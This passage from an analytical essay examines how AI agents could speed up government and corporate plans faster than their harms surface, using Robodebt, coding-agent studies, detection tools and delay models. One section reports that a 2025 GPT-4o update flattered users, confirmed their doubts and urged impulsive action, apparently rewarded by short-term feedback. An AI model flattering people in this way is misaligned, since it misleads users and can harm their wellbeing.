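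Agents can also do longer jobs. Those in *DraftNEPABench* wrote one section at a time from sources chosen for them. About a year later, the agents in *DRAFT-Bench* worked through whole design jobs as the requirements changed. The two tests are too different to compare directly, but they fit a 2025 finding by the research organisation METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete had been doubling about every seven months.

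The wide use of AI and the longer tasks it can do weaken part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, but they don't refute the part about organisations. A court's calendar stays the same even if its lawyers use chatbots every day. The Emirates' programme has strong political backing, money and few opponents, yet it still spent seven months mostly on arrangements. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that the typical ministry will change slowly.

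The main concern here is less the typical ministry than a few determined governments and companies, which could carry out particular plans very quickly even if average diffusion stays slow for decades. Much of the argument for slow diffusion rests on the caution people show when mistakes are dangerous, but a principal can decide to be less cautious. The Transportation Department is a safety regulator and would normally slow others down, yet its leaders are speeding up its own work by asking for rules that are merely good enough. So far it has been held back mostly by law, such as the duty to consult the public and give reasons, and not by difficulty getting people to use the tool.

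### Which plans speed up first

AI can most speed up plans that act on people through records, such as a new rule about who gets a benefit, a licence, a loan or a tax inspection. Agents can draft the rule, change the software and decide individual cases. The principal often has the legal power already, and nothing has to be built. Companies can move even faster because they don't need a public consultation to make changes such as adjusting how a landlord's software sets rents.

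Programmes with many similar sites come next, if permits, contracts or inspections are holding them back. Examples include solar farms, phone masts and the ministry's water filters. AI agents could speed these programmes up severalfold, after which the supply of workers and materials would limit them. Slow rollout has also protected people best in these programmes.

AI does least to speed up single large structures, such as dams, and schemes in which the physical work already takes longer than the paperwork. Faster office work would let a government begin more of these projects, but each would take nearly as long to build as it does now.

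This order matters for the lags because when a plan works through records, its damage tends to appear as debt, missed treatment or lost work, which can have many other causes. Some of that damage appears quickly. A family whose benefit stops by mistake may miss the rent within a month, so M is short, and an office that answers complaints promptly could stop the plan in time. But if the agents work through every case in seven weeks, and complaints take three months to reach someone who can halt the work, the rollout is complete before anyone acts on the first complaint.

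## What has happened where automated execution outran its consequences?

Plans that work through records are the easiest for AI agents to speed up. Australia's government carried out one such plan, known as Robodebt, very quickly without AI. Between 2015 and 2019, it used simple automation to claim back welfare payments from hundreds of thousands of people, often demanding money they did not owe. Two later cases did involve AI. OpenAI released a version of its chatbot that flattered people and withdrew it within days. Software developers adopted coding agents that raised their output but seem to have left them with code that was harder to work on.

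### A year of reviews every week

Australian benefits depend on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often show only what an employer paid over a year. The welfare department's software divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income a person had declared, the department treated the difference as undeclared income unless the person could prove otherwise.

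Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, A$26,000 in total, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. Averaging spreads her income across all 26 fortnights at A$1,000 each, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits.

Officials had compared the same records for years, but they used to treat a mismatch only as a reason to look further. Australia's acting Ombudsman reported in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) that the comparison produced about 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated the 20,000 or so with the highest risk. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Automation removed the limit set by staffing, and for 2016–17 the department expected to carry out about 783,000 reviews, 39 times as many as before.

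A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, later investigated the scheme. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes a rollout that began in small steps. The department ran pilots in 2015 and released the online system to about 1,000 people from July 2016. In September it began sending 20,000 notices a week, as many as staff had once reviewed in a year. The pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected to calculate most debts from averages. Starting small gave no protection, because the department launched the full system before anyone had properly evaluated the pilots.

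The department could also send letters much faster than it could deal with the replies, just as land in the Virgin Lands had been ploughed faster than it could be sown. It left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. When the online system failed, the department had to bring in many temporary staff to handle enquiries.

### Four months to see the harm, three years to stop it

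The damage appeared quickly. By December 2016 newspapers were running many stories about false debts. Some people had first heard of their debt from a collection agency, and one report concerned a young man's suicide. Complaints and enquiries to the Ombudsman about the welfare agency rose from 835 in July 2016 to 1,563 in January 2017. The Royal Commission judged that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017, so M and D together lasted about four months from the full launch.

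R took nearly three years. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income.

Most of the reviews took place during that delay. According to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), there were 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards. Only 19% of the eventual total was complete when the harm became plain, compared with about 90% in the Virgin Lands. Stopping the scheme early could have spared most of the people it later reached.

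Speed made each month of delay more harmful. After January 2017 the department carried out roughly 27,000 reviews a month, compared with about 1,700 under the old process. In the model of the wells, r is large and is multiplied by an S that is almost entirely R. The comparison of monthly reviews probably understates the effect of automation, because the old reviews covered the most suspicious files and staff checked the facts before claiming money.

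### Why the delay was so long

The Royal Commission attributes the delay mostly to concealment and refusal. Government lawyers warned in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet left out the averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change.

In January 2017 the department paused the system to fix some of its problems, and the Ombudsman began to investigate. The pause could have ended the scheme, but the Ombudsman did not get honest answers. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that one official engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015. The Commission cleared the four other people it investigated.

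In April 2017 Glenn reported that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available to it. He also said that a more gradual rollout could have reduced many of the problems, and recommended that any expansion proceed in steps. The department resumed the scheme, and for the next two years ministers and officials cited the report to critics as proof that the scheme was lawful.

Other warnings had little effect. An appeals tribunal overturned individual debts because an average can't prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish the decisions. In August 2018 a law firm sent draft advice that the method was not permissible, and officials never had the draft finalized. Two court cases in 2019 finally led the government to consult its Solicitor-General,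 who advised in September that averages alone could not establish a debt.

AI agents could have noticed the pattern in the tribunal's decisions within minutes, but this would not have shortened the delay much, because officials already had the evidence and chose not to act on it.

The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the department raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 of them. It had hoped that the package of measures that included Robodebt would save A$1.7 billion over five years.

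Repairing the harm from robodebt is taking much longer than the scheme itself lasted. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. People who ask for an individual assessment won't be paid until at least mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. That is more than eight years after the government stopped the practice, and recovery will probably take even longer because money doesn't necessarily end the distress.

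### A flattering chatbot

OpenAI stopped a harmful rollout far sooner in April 2025, when it had both the means and the will. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version tried too hard to please. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

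OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old model back by 29 April and that paying users were due to get it later that day. The stopping lag was only about three days, but OpenAI had released the update on a single day, so most users had probably received it before the company responded. Restoring the old version was simple because OpenAI controlled every copy.

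Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update's automated evaluations generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over those testers.

OpenAI also said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings. People tend to enjoy flattery, so the fault probably helped produce the good results. As with the first harvests in the Virgin Lands, the same thing that made the plan harmful also raised the early measure of success. A bigger trial with the same measure would have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

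Much less is known about slower effects. OpenAI says such behaviour raises concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, but doesn't estimate how many people it harmed. A post on the company's user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), links to a randomised trial of chatbots' psychological effects by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. That trial was already complete when OpenAI withdrew the update, so it can't show how the update affected people during those few days.

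Finding out would be difficult. Someone who left a job or stopped taking a medicine that weekend might have done so anyway, and nearly everyone received the update at once, so there are few unaffected users to compare. The small test before the launch would offer a better comparison, since some users had the new version and others didn't. Researchers would need to follow both groups for months and ask about more than whether they liked the replies.

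The few days of flattery from GPT-4o's update may have done most people no lasting harm. Milder flattery is more worrying, because people might not notice it within a weekend, and it could then affect hundreds of millions of them for months. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, which is evidence that it could respond to an obvious fault, but not much evidence about how long a subtle one would last.

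### Fast code that becomes harder to change

Researchers have measured both the speed and the later harm in software projects where AI agents did much of the work. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent that can change many files and run tests. The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for the settings files that Cursor users often add to a project, and dated each project's adoption from the first such file. They found 806 projects, most of which adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. Half had no more than three contributors.

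For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor, matching them to the adopters by programming language and recent activity. They used these projects and the adopters' earlier records to estimate what each adopter would have produced without the tool. The measured effect of adoption is the difference between this estimate and what the adopter actually produced.

Every month, a scanning program measured two signs of trouble in each project's code, warnings and complexity. Warnings mark places where the code may contain a fault or breaks a common rule. Complexity is a score for how hard the code is to follow, which rises, for instance, when conditions sit inside other conditions.

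In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as expected. The gain disappeared after two months. Warnings and complexity also rose but stayed high, averaging 30% and 42% above the expected level.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used similar methods to study agents that work more independently, such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin, which can complete a whole change and submit it for the project to accept. They separated projects that had already used an AI editor from those with no sign of earlier use, and followed both groups until November 2025.

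| Measure | Cursor | Agents, no earlier AI editor | Agents, after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 806 | 401 | 117 |
| Comparison projects | 1,380 | 606 | 73 |
| Saved changes in the first month or so | +55% | +111% | +16% to +28% |
| Lines added, average after adoption | +29% | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings, average after adoption | +30% | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
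| Complexity, average after adoption | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Early gains don't always fade. Six months after adopting agents, projects where agents were the first visible AI tool were still adding far more code than expected. Projects that already had an AI editor gained little, and by the sixth month they were adding 61% fewer lines than expected, although this estimate rests on a small sample. Code complexity rose in both groups.

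### How yesterday's code slows today's work

To change a program safely, a developer has to understand the parts the change might affect. The more rules and exceptions the code has, the longer this takes and the more likely mistakes are. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that builds up when code is written with shortcuts.

He and his colleagues tested this by checking whether a rise in a project's complexity one month predicts less new code the next. Their published coefficient implies that doubling complexity cuts the lines added the following month by about 39%, although they report 64.5% in the text, which does not match the coefficient. By that coefficient, the 42% rise in complexity would cut the lines added by about 22%.

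This loss is substantial but too small to explain why the gain from Cursor vanished, since complexity would have to rise by roughly 300% to cancel the whole gain. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and used it less. A project's output remained higher in months when someone was still editing its Cursor settings. Much of the apparent slowdown may therefore come from people giving up the tool rather than from delayed harm.

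Checking can also take more of the time of the people who know a project best. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines Microsoft's open-source projects after the 2021 preview of GitHub Copilot, an early tool that suggested code as people typed. The least active contributors saved 43.5% more changes. The core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and saved 19% fewer changes of their own. Copilot in 2021 was far weaker than current agents, so the exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest. But D may grow in any plan where agents produce work faster than experts can check it, because those experts are often the most likely to notice early damage.

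### How solid is the cost?

The software evidence is less alarming than the averages suggest. When He and colleagues accounted for project size, Cursor no longer had a clear effect on warnings. Adopters had more doubtful code largely because they had more code. Their code was still about 9% more complex than code in comparable projects, so some of the added complexity seems to come from how it was written.

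The lasting rise in warnings and complexity also depends on the statistical method. He and colleagues found that output rose under all three methods they tried, but under one they found no significant change in warnings or complexity, perhaps because that method works with small groups of projects and is less able to detect an effect. They therefore advise caution about the results on quality. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, complexity in projects that already used an AI editor was above the expected level two months before the first agent's work appeared, so the agents can't have caused all of the increase.

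Most of the additional warnings were about things like naming and tidiness. Security warnings are more serious, but their number was still small. In a rough sample from the projects that adopted Cursor, new ones rose from 1.8 to 3.8 per project each month. The complexity score was designed for human readers, so it may overstate how hard the code will be for agents to maintain. Both studies cover tools from 2024 and 2025, and agents have improved a lot since then.

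There is strong evidence that coding agents raised early output and moderately good evidence that they caused lasting harm, though the size of that harm is uncertain.

### How far the cases resemble a large plan

| Case | What sped up the work | When harm could be seen | What happened next | Main difference from ploughing a steppe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Simple automation | Within about four months | Nearly three more years of averaging | No slow natural process hid the harm |
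| GPT-4o update | Central release of software | Within three days | Quick withdrawal | One company could restore the old version |
| Coding agents | AI agents | Complexity at once, slower work over months | Most projects carried on | Developers can rewrite bad code |

Robodebt is politically the closest to the schemes that James C. Scott described. A central office replaced people's irregular earnings with an easy-to-process average, and applied it to people who had little power to object. But Australia also had a free press, courts and an Ombudsman, which Scott would have expected to protect people much better than a Soviet ministry did. They stopped the scheme only after it had carried out more than a million reviews. This is fairly strong evidence that fast execution can do great harm in a democracy when R is long. It provides little evidence about a long M, because the harm was visible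 almost at once.

The coding projects more closely resemble the ploughing of a steppe in how the damage builds up. Complexity accumulates while output looks excellent, just as humus can decline through years of good harvests. But a developer can measure complexity on the day it appears. The people who gain from the speed also usually bear the harm, so they have a reason to fix it, whereas a ministry that ploughs a steppe may leave the harm to farmers twenty years later.

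Robodebt and the GPT-4o update, like Scott's cases, are well known because they went wrong. The study by He and colleagues included every project that met its selection criteria, whatever the results, so it is better evidence of what usually happens, at least in small open-source projects.

None of these three cases involved AI agents carrying out a large ecological plan before its damage could appear. In all three, the harm came through records or software, and a principal can cancel a debt or restore an old version far more easily than anyone can replace lost soil. Because there is no direct observation of AI agents to support extending these cases to dams and farmland, that inference relies on calculations of how long harm lags behind execution and on the older schemes.

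It is too early to draw much comfort from this, because agents that can manage long jobs are only a year or two old. If a government had used them to plough a dry steppe in 2025, serious erosion of the steppe's heavier soils would not begin until about 2031, assuming they behaved like those of northern Kazakhstan.

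## Can AI also detect and undo the damage faster?

AI agents that speed up a plan could also watch for its damage, warn the people in charge and help with repairs. If AI shortened every part of the stopping lag by the same proportion as the rollout, S/T would stay the same, and a fast plan would be no further along than a slow one when it was halted. But AI can shorten only D, R and part of the repair, because M depends on things like rubber, soil and lungs.

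This limits how much extra speed better detection can offset. In the model of the wells, M is four years of the six-year stopping lag. Even if AI cut both D and R to zero, crews could work only about 1.5 times as fast (6/4) without fitting more filters before the halt. In general, the break-even speed-up is S/M.

For some plans the limit is high. Robodebt's harm was plain after about four months, but the government took 38 months to stop the scheme. If ministers had acted as soon as the harm was plain, the scheme could have run about nine times as fast without reaching more people. Effective action on CFCs took 53 years, and about 40 of those years passed before the first credible warning, so an instant response to that warning would have allowed only about a third more speed.

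### Watching land from space

Satellites repeatedly photograph the same ground in visible and infrared light. Healthy leaves absorb red light and reflect infrared, so comparing the two indicates how green a place is. A machine-learning program trained on labelled examples can classify every patch of a country each year as forest, crops, pasture or bare soil. Cleared forest shows up almost at once, but soil damage is harder to see, especially while crops are still growing on it.

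In *Desertification Forecasting in Semi-Arid Regions*, Da Silva and Bandeira (2026) divided Ceará, a dry state in north-eastern Brazil, into about 30,000 cells roughly 2.2 kilometres across. They scored each cell from 0 to 1 by how much pasture or bare ground it contained. The average score rose from 0.238 in 2000 to 0.350 in 2023, or about 0.005 a year. In a given year, many cells didn't change while others rose or fell sharply, and the standard deviation of the cells' yearly changes was more than ten times the average rise.

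Satellites can therefore show that a region is deteriorating long before they can show it for any one place. If the jumps were independent, it would take about 450 cells to distinguish one year's trend from chance, or about 450 years of watching a single cell. Neighbouring cells tend to change together, so the real number is higher. If a plan's damage were this gradual, a trial on a few farms would reveal very little of it, however good the satellites were.

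The choice of score also matters. Da Silva and Bandeira's score suits Ceará, where pasture often replaces native scrub, but it treats all land except pasture and bare ground as undamaged. A wheat field would score zero while its soil was losing humus. Under the same rule, ploughing the Kazakh steppe might even have counted as an improvement if the original grassland had been classed as pasture.

### Sorting complaints by the million

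When harm affects people directly, they often describe it online before any official body has studied it. For *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 for harms from AI. The model kept 575,000 posts, summarised each one and sorted them into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions. When OpenAI withdrew a chatbot model that some users had grown attached to, posts about grief surged within days. The researchers say the method cuts the time to detect a harm from months to days.

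To check the first step, two researchers read 50 posts that the model had kept as being about AI harm and 50 that it had rejected. It had wrongly kept about 15 and wrongly rejected one. From this sample, Rowe and colleagues report that the model finds 97% of relevant posts. But the model rejected about five million posts. If one in 50 of those was relevant, it missed about 100,000 and found closer to 80% of relevant posts. This lower estimate is uncertain because it relies on a single post, and even 80% would be enough to detect a sudden rise in complaints.

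The method can't find a harm until people write about it. More than 70% of the posts concerned harm to the writer, and worries such as the concentration of power were too rare to form their own category. People also need to suspect the cause, and a villager with a strange illness is unlikely to write a post about a water filter that has worked well for four years.

Sorting complaints faster would help most when the complaints are numerous, scattered and about something recent. It would have done little about Robodebt, because officials already had the evidence.

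### Estimating a late effect from early results

Economists have a method for estimating an effect before it has happened. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines data on two groups. The first group took part in a trial, so researchers know who received the programme and what the early results were, but not the long-term results. For the second group, researchers know both the early and long-term results but not who received any programme.

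The second group shows how well early results predict late ones. Researchers apply that prediction, called the surrogate index, to everyone in the trial:

long-term effect = average predicted late outcome with the programme − average predicted late outcome without it.

Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which researchers had followed for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The gain was 11.7 points over the first 18 months, but it later faded. The surrogate index combined the same 18 months of data on jobs, earnings and benefits with the records of 13,725 people in three other parts of California, and estimated the nine-year gain at 6.1 points. Researchers could therefore have had nearly the right answer more than seven years sooner. With only three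 months of data, the index's estimate was 1.1 points.

The method needs a fair comparison within the trial, and early results must predict late ones in the same way in both groups. The programme must also affect the late outcome only through the early results that researchers measured. This last assumption, called surrogacy, fails when a plan acts through a new channel.

Suppose the health ministry predicts long-term health from the number of stomach infections in the first two years. In villages with older filters, fewer infections meant better health later. The new filters also prevent infections, so the ministry predicts better health. But the new filters start to leak a metal in year four, and the old records don't reflect this. More data from the villages with older filters would only make the wrong prediction look more precise.

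The data in the basic method are not enough to test the surrogacy assumption, because no one in either group has a record of both the programme and the late outcome. Without the assumption, the Riverside data are consistent with anything from a fall of 18.6 points to a rise of 12.4. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) addresses a related problem, in which an unrecorded factor, such as motivation, affects both early and late results.

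Technology companies have the most experience with estimates of this kind. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of them thought changes rarely help at first and harm later, or the reverse. At Netflix, for example, decisions based on two weeks of data agreed with decisions based on two months in 95% of 200 tests.

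This is encouraging for small changes to websites, but less so for large plans. Two months is short compared with most of the lags in this subject, and the experts agreed that a surrogate works well only for the kind of experiment it came from. Companies also tend to end obviously bad tests early, so they have less evidence about how harmful changes develop.

The exceptions can matter a great deal. For a random group of users, Facebook turned off some of the rules that kept low-quality material, such as clickbait, out of their feeds. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment.

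Facebook could detect this reversal because most of its users still had the old rules. When people fall ill in year five, a ten-year rollout of the filters would still have 5,000 untreated wells for comparison, while a one-year rollout would have none. AI can search old data for a substitute, but it can't recreate a group of villages that never got the filters.

### Predicting damage before it exists

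A simulation can warn of damage before M is over, but it can't shorten M. Nobody can fully check the prediction until M ends, so its value depends on how accurate similar models have been elsewhere.

Da Silva and Bandeira also tried to forecast changes in Ceará's land. They trained a neural network on ten kinds of data, including rainfall, temperature and slope, and compared it with a forecast of no change. In the south of the state, which they had kept out of the training data, the network's error was 1.6% lower one year ahead and 4.4% lower four years ahead. A separate model, which was also given the actual weather of the year it was predicting, explained less than 5% of the variation in next year's changes across the state. They conclude that such forecasts are reliable for the regional trend but not for single cells.

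An earlier version of their network scored about 0.88 out of 1 on a standard measure of how closely its maps matched the real ones, mainly because most land looks much the same from year to year. But it predicted a slight fall in average degradation for 2018–2023, when degradation actually rose. An official who saw the high score and the forecast could easily have approved more clearing.

Another weakness of erosion models is that researchers often train them on the output of a standard formula, because measuring soil loss in the field is slow and expensive. The formula multiplies factors for rainfall, soil, slope, plant cover and conservation practice. Lahiri, Shafee and Fehringer (2026) explain in *When Proxy Prediction Becomes Equation Reconstruction* that a model given the same factors as inputs can score almost perfectly just by relearning the multiplication.

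They then blurred, hid or added errors to the soil factor to see which models still performed well. The best ones kept the formula's estimate and learned a correction to it. This makes the models more robust to poor soil maps, but Lahiri and colleagues did not compare any of the models' estimates with measured soil loss. The formula also covers only erosion by water, so even an excellent copy of it would not have helped Khrushchev predict wind erosion.

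Engineers can predict silting better, because they can measure how much silt a river carries and how much a reservoir holds. Even so, a modern simulation based on the Sanmenxia planners' hopes for tree planting upstream would have produced a similar mistake in much less time. Models probably help most with steady, well-measured physical processes, and least when the damage depends on a new material or on what people will do.

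### Alerts that get no answer

Methane leaks are a good test of whether faster detection leads to faster action. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas. The UN Environment Programme runs a system that uses satellites to find large leaks from oil and gas sites and notifies the government or company responsible. *AI helping UN detect methane emissions* (2026), from the UN information office UNRIC, says the system uses AI to identify the leaks.

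The system has cut D to days, but most alerts get no response. Down To Earth's *Plug the leaks* reported in October 2025 that the system had sent more than 3,500 alerts and that the share receiving a response had risen from 1% to 12% in a year. The International Energy Agency's *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System* gives about the same share for all of 2025. By July 2026, the share was only 13%, according to Global Issues' *Satellites can now spot methane leaks in real time* (2026).

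This is disappointing because a leak is an easy kind of damage to deal with. The satellite shows where it is, the equipment usually has an owner, and the owner can often sell the gas it saves. A principal has much less reason to act on dry soil or a slow rise in illness.

The programme has still done some good. Baker reports in *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane ‘super-emitters’ since 2023* that 41 very large sources in 11 countries have stopped leaking after alerts. Those sources had released about 1.2 million tonnes of methane since early 2023. Global Issues adds that ten countries already meet the UN's target of investigating and fixing 80% of major leaks. R can evidently be short where a government has decided it should be. AI agents could then help by finding the owner, drafting the order and booking the repair crew.

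### Removing filters as fast as crews fitted them

The break-even calculation counts a site as harmed as soon as the plan reaches it. This is right for a worker who has breathed in asbestos. But the ministry's filters hurt nobody until they begin to release metal in year four, so removing one before then prevents all of its harm. If AI speeds up fitting the filters, it may also speed up removing them.

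The table assumes that the first filter reveals the fault and that removal starts at the halt, with the oldest filters first. A toxic well-year is one well giving poisoned water for one year.

| Fitted per year | Removed per year | D + R | Filters fitted by the halt | Toxic well-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 years | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 years | 10,000 | 20,000 |
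| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 weeks | 10,000 | about 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2 years | 6,000 | about 2,200 |

For damage like this, the case for speed is fairly strong. A fast rollout does less harm than a slow one if AI also halves D + R, and far less if AI cuts D + R to ten weeks. No speed-up in detection could do this for asbestos. In the last row, fitting slowly and removing quickly prevents most of the harm with no improvement in detection, so a ministry with fast AI agents might do best to use their speed only for the removal.

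Software can also quickly reverse plans that work through records, for example by cancelling a debt or restoring a benefit in seconds. Robodebt's refunds took much longer, but mostly for legal and political reasons.

### When nature sets the pace of repair

Living things often recover slowly after people stop harming them. Hocherman and colleagues cite studies of farms that switched to organic methods, where butterfly abundance was still increasing after 25 years and the number of plant species after 30. An AI agent could handle the paperwork for the switch in an afternoon, but the butterflies would recover hardly any sooner.

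Recovery takes even longer when a pollutant has built up, and it can take many times longer than the rollout that caused the damage. About 60% of the mercury that now settles out of the air comes from old human pollution that land and sea release again. Models suggest this release would continue for centuries even if all new emissions stopped. In China's Yangtze basin, phosphorus built up over a few decades, and a return to earlier levels could take centuries to millennia.

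Delay makes this worse because the stock keeps growing. For mercury, each five-year delay in cutting emissions reduces the policy's benefit by about 14%. Acting sooner therefore helps even when recovery is very slow, which is a good reason to want AI to shorten D and R.

Sometimes restoring the old conditions does not bring back the old state, which ecologists call hysteresis. For example, a lake might be clear because underwater plants hold the mud in place. If the fertiliser washing in from farms reaches, say, 100 tonnes a year, algae cloud the water and the plants die. Loose mud then keeps the water cloudy, so new plants can't get enough light. Cutting the fertiliser to 90 tonnes, which was harmless before, doesn't clear the water. The lake may clear only below 40 tonnes, or it may never clear.

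Hocherman and colleagues describe something similar in the Baltic Sea, where countries have reduced nutrient flows but recovery has lagged far behind. Feedback loops hinder the natural removal of nitrogen from the water. If fast execution pushes every lake in a region past its threshold before the first one turns cloudy, a prompt halt will come too late for all of them.

An early recovery can also be misleading. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* (Eppinga, Pérez-Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model of people who harvest a forest and depend on the species living in it. When the forest shrinks, species disappear gradually, and only half of the eventual loss has occurred after 50 years. In some runs, the system seemed to recover from a sudden loss of trees and then collapsed. The model is deliberately simple and leaves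 out changes in technology and behaviour, so it doesn't show how common this is. But it gives a reason to keep monitoring closely after a repair, even if the monitoring is fast and accurate and the first results look good.

### Acting quickly on old information

Many plans don't simply stop when damage appears. The principal adjusts them, looks at the results and adjusts them again. A simple equation shows how delay can turn these corrections into a new source of damage:

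x′(t) = −k·x(t − τ).

Suppose the groundwater under a farming district is 10 metres below its target, and an authority limits pumping to bring it back.

- x(t) is the distance from the target at time t, which starts at −10 metres.
- x′(t) is how fast that distance is changing.
- k is the strength of the correction, or the share of the recorded gap that the authority tries to close each year.
- τ (the Greek letter tau) is the delay in years, so x(t − τ) is the gap as it was τ years ago.

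The minus sign means that the authority always pushes towards the target. If its information were up to date, a larger k would close the gap sooner. With a delay, the result depends on k multiplied by τ.

This follows from trying a solution of the form x = e^(λt), which gives λ = −k·e^(−λτ). The water can approach its target without swinging past it only if λ is a real negative number. Substituting λ = −s gives k = s·e^(−sτ). The right-hand side has a maximum of 1/(eτ), at s = 1/τ. If kτ is greater than 1/e, or about 0.37, no such solution exists and the level oscillates around the target.

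The swings stay the same size when λ is purely imaginary, λ = iω. This first happens when ω = k and ωτ = π/2, so kτ is about 1.57 and each full swing lasts 4τ. If kτ is larger, the swings grow without limit, because the correction arrives so late that it mostly adds to the next error.

If τ is six years, as in the stopping lag for the wells, oscillation starts when k is above about 0.06 per year, and the swings grow when k is above about 0.26 per year. The table assumes that the water had been 10 metres too low for at least six years.

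| k per year | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7 metres too low after 6 years | About 1 metre too low after 30 years, with no overshoot |
| 0.2 | On target after 5 years | 7 metres too high after 11 years, then shrinking swings |
| 0.3 | On target after just over 3 years | 13 metres too high after about 9 years, then growing swings |

In the last case, the authority reaches its target quickly but then floods the district, because it keeps responding for six more years to a shortage that has ended. The final error is larger than the original one. With real groundwater, physical limits would stop the swings from growing forever, but farmers would have lost their crops by then.

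Fast AI agents could easily increase k without reducing τ. According to Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy agentic AI across 50% of government*, the Emirates' systems should monitor changes and introduce improvements in real time. This sounds sensible for a queue at a passport office, where the information is only minutes old. But agents managing soil, groundwater or the supply of trained doctors might be responding instantly to the effects of decisions made years before.

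Better detection helps. If AI removed D and R for the wells, τ would fall from six years to four, and the two limits would rise to about 0.09 and 0.39. The authority could then correct 1.5 times as strongly with the same stability, and 1.5 is also the break-even speed-up for the rollout.

The equation also describes an authority that doesn't account for what it has already done. Engineers often handle delays by keeping track of corrections whose effects have not yet appeared and subtracting them from the next one. AI agents could do this well, and it would prevent most of the overshoot if they had an accurate model of how the water responds to pumping. But they would have to wait six years to find out whether the model was right.

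## Is it better to go slowly, or to go fast and learn?

AI can't make slow damage appear sooner, so someone has to decide how much of a plan to carry out before the evidence arrives. Some economists recommend a slow start, because harm may come to light while people can still change most of the plan. Others recommend early use, because many harms can't appear until somebody uses the thing that causes them. They disagree mostly about how people learn, and a long delay between use and visible damage changes the debate.

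### What waiting is worth

When a step is irreversible, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced the idea to decisions about developing land. The example here uses invented numbers and follows the simple version in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997).

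A government can plough a district of grassland now or wait ten years and then decide. Ploughing now brings a benefit of 20 in the first decade. After that, the land brings 100 if the soil holds (a 60% chance) or a loss of 80 if the soil blows away (40%). Nobody can turn the fields back into grassland. To keep the arithmetic simple, the grassland is worth zero here.

| Choice | First decade | Afterwards, on average | Total |
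|---|---|---|---|
| Plough now | 20 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 | 48 |
| Wait, then decide with no new evidence | 0 | 28 | 28 |
| Wait, learn about the soil, then decide | 0 | 0.6 × 100 = 60 | 60 |

If ten years will show whether the soil holds, waiting is worth 60, more than the 48 from ploughing now. A planner who works only with averages values waiting at 28 and so ploughs. Fisher admits that generations of cost–benefit analysts, himself included, have reasoned this way. The option value is the difference between waiting with and without the evidence, 60 − 28 = 32.

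An irreversible step can still be the right choice after accounting for option value. If the first decade's harvests were worth more than 32, the government should plough at once and accept the risk. Waiting has option value only if the planner learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. If the soil takes 30 years to show its condition, a government that waits only ten gives up harvests worth 20 and learns nothing.

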